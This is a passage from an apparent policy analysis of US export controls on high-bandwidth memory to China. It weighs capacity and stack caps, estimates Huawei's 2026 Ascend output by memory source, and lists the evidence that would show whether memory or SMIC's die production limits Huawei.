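The control could also limit how much data memory can hold. Huawei's Ascend 950PR shows why capacity matters. It has 128 GB of memory, as much as the 910C, but half the 910C's bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks the chip probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory in phones. Huawei designed it for processing prompts, where bandwidth matters less.

A density limit does not cover this kind of memory, but a capacity limit low enough to matter would also cover memory for ordinary phones and servers, which BIS has tried not to restrict. CXMT also makes LPDDR in large volumes, so a capacity limit would have little effect on Huawei. Capacity would be more useful as one factor in reviewing a license application than as a reason to require one.

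A limit on the number of stacks would be more effective. BIS could let each manufacturer sell a small amount of HBM to Chinese buyers with harmless uses, such as network equipment, and refuse the rest. It already caps sales of certain finished processors to China at half their US volume. A cap on total bandwidth would be harder to exploit than a cap on stacks, because a full-speed HBM3E stack has 2.7 times the bandwidth of an HBM2E stack.

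A cap would have worked best in December 2024. If Samsung had delivered its other 4.4 million stacks evenly over the first eleven months of that year, its normal rate would have been 400,000 a month. BIS could have held Samsung to that rate until the compliance date, which would have allowed ordinary orders and kept about 6.6 million stacks out of China.

The weakness of any cap is that Chinese companies can pass memory on to each other, as they reportedly did for Huawei. Counting sales by manufacturer would be easier than counting them by buyer, because there are only three manufacturers, but it would not show who ended up with the memory.

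### How to tell what is limiting Huawei

The argument about the limit partly depends on whether memory is what holds back Chinese AI chips. Huawei's output also depends on the stockpiles and on how many processor dies SMIC can make without the most advanced lithography machines, so a low production figure does not show which factor is responsible.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend processors:

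| Memory source | Processors |
|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
| Remaining stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and make fewer processors in 2026. Their forecast for Chinese HBM looks about right, but the foreign stock lasted longer than they expected, and Huawei put other memory in half its chips. If Huawei still had enough stacks for several hundred thousand processors at the start of 2026, a complete lack of memory did not limit it in 2025. It may have been short of good dies or saving memory for later.

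Huawei's stockpiles would provide better evidence. Finished processor dies with no HBM would mean that memory is the limit, while plenty of HBM with no spare dies would suggest that the limit is SMIC's die production. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million of the older 910B, far more than the 805,000 processors they thought Huawei would ship. Evidence that the unused dies exist would support their view that memory was the bottleneck.

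Comparing HBM2E prices in China and South Korea would help separate the control's effect from that of the worldwide memory shortage, because the shortage raises prices everywhere, while the control should make HBM2E more expensive in China. Teardowns could also show where the memory in new Ascend chips came from and, if the stacks carry manufacturing dates, whether it left Korea before the deadline. Samsung's monthly shipments to each Chinese customer would show how much of the buying was a rush rather than ordinary demand.

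Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. If so, 2027 will be the first full year in which Huawei has to rely on Chinese, smuggled or slower memory. If SMIC's output of dies keeps rising that year while production of processors with HBM stays close to what the Chinese memory supply allows, the control will be the most likely explanation for the gap. But CXMT should also be supplying more HBM3E by then, so the control could be working and still have less and less effect on total production.
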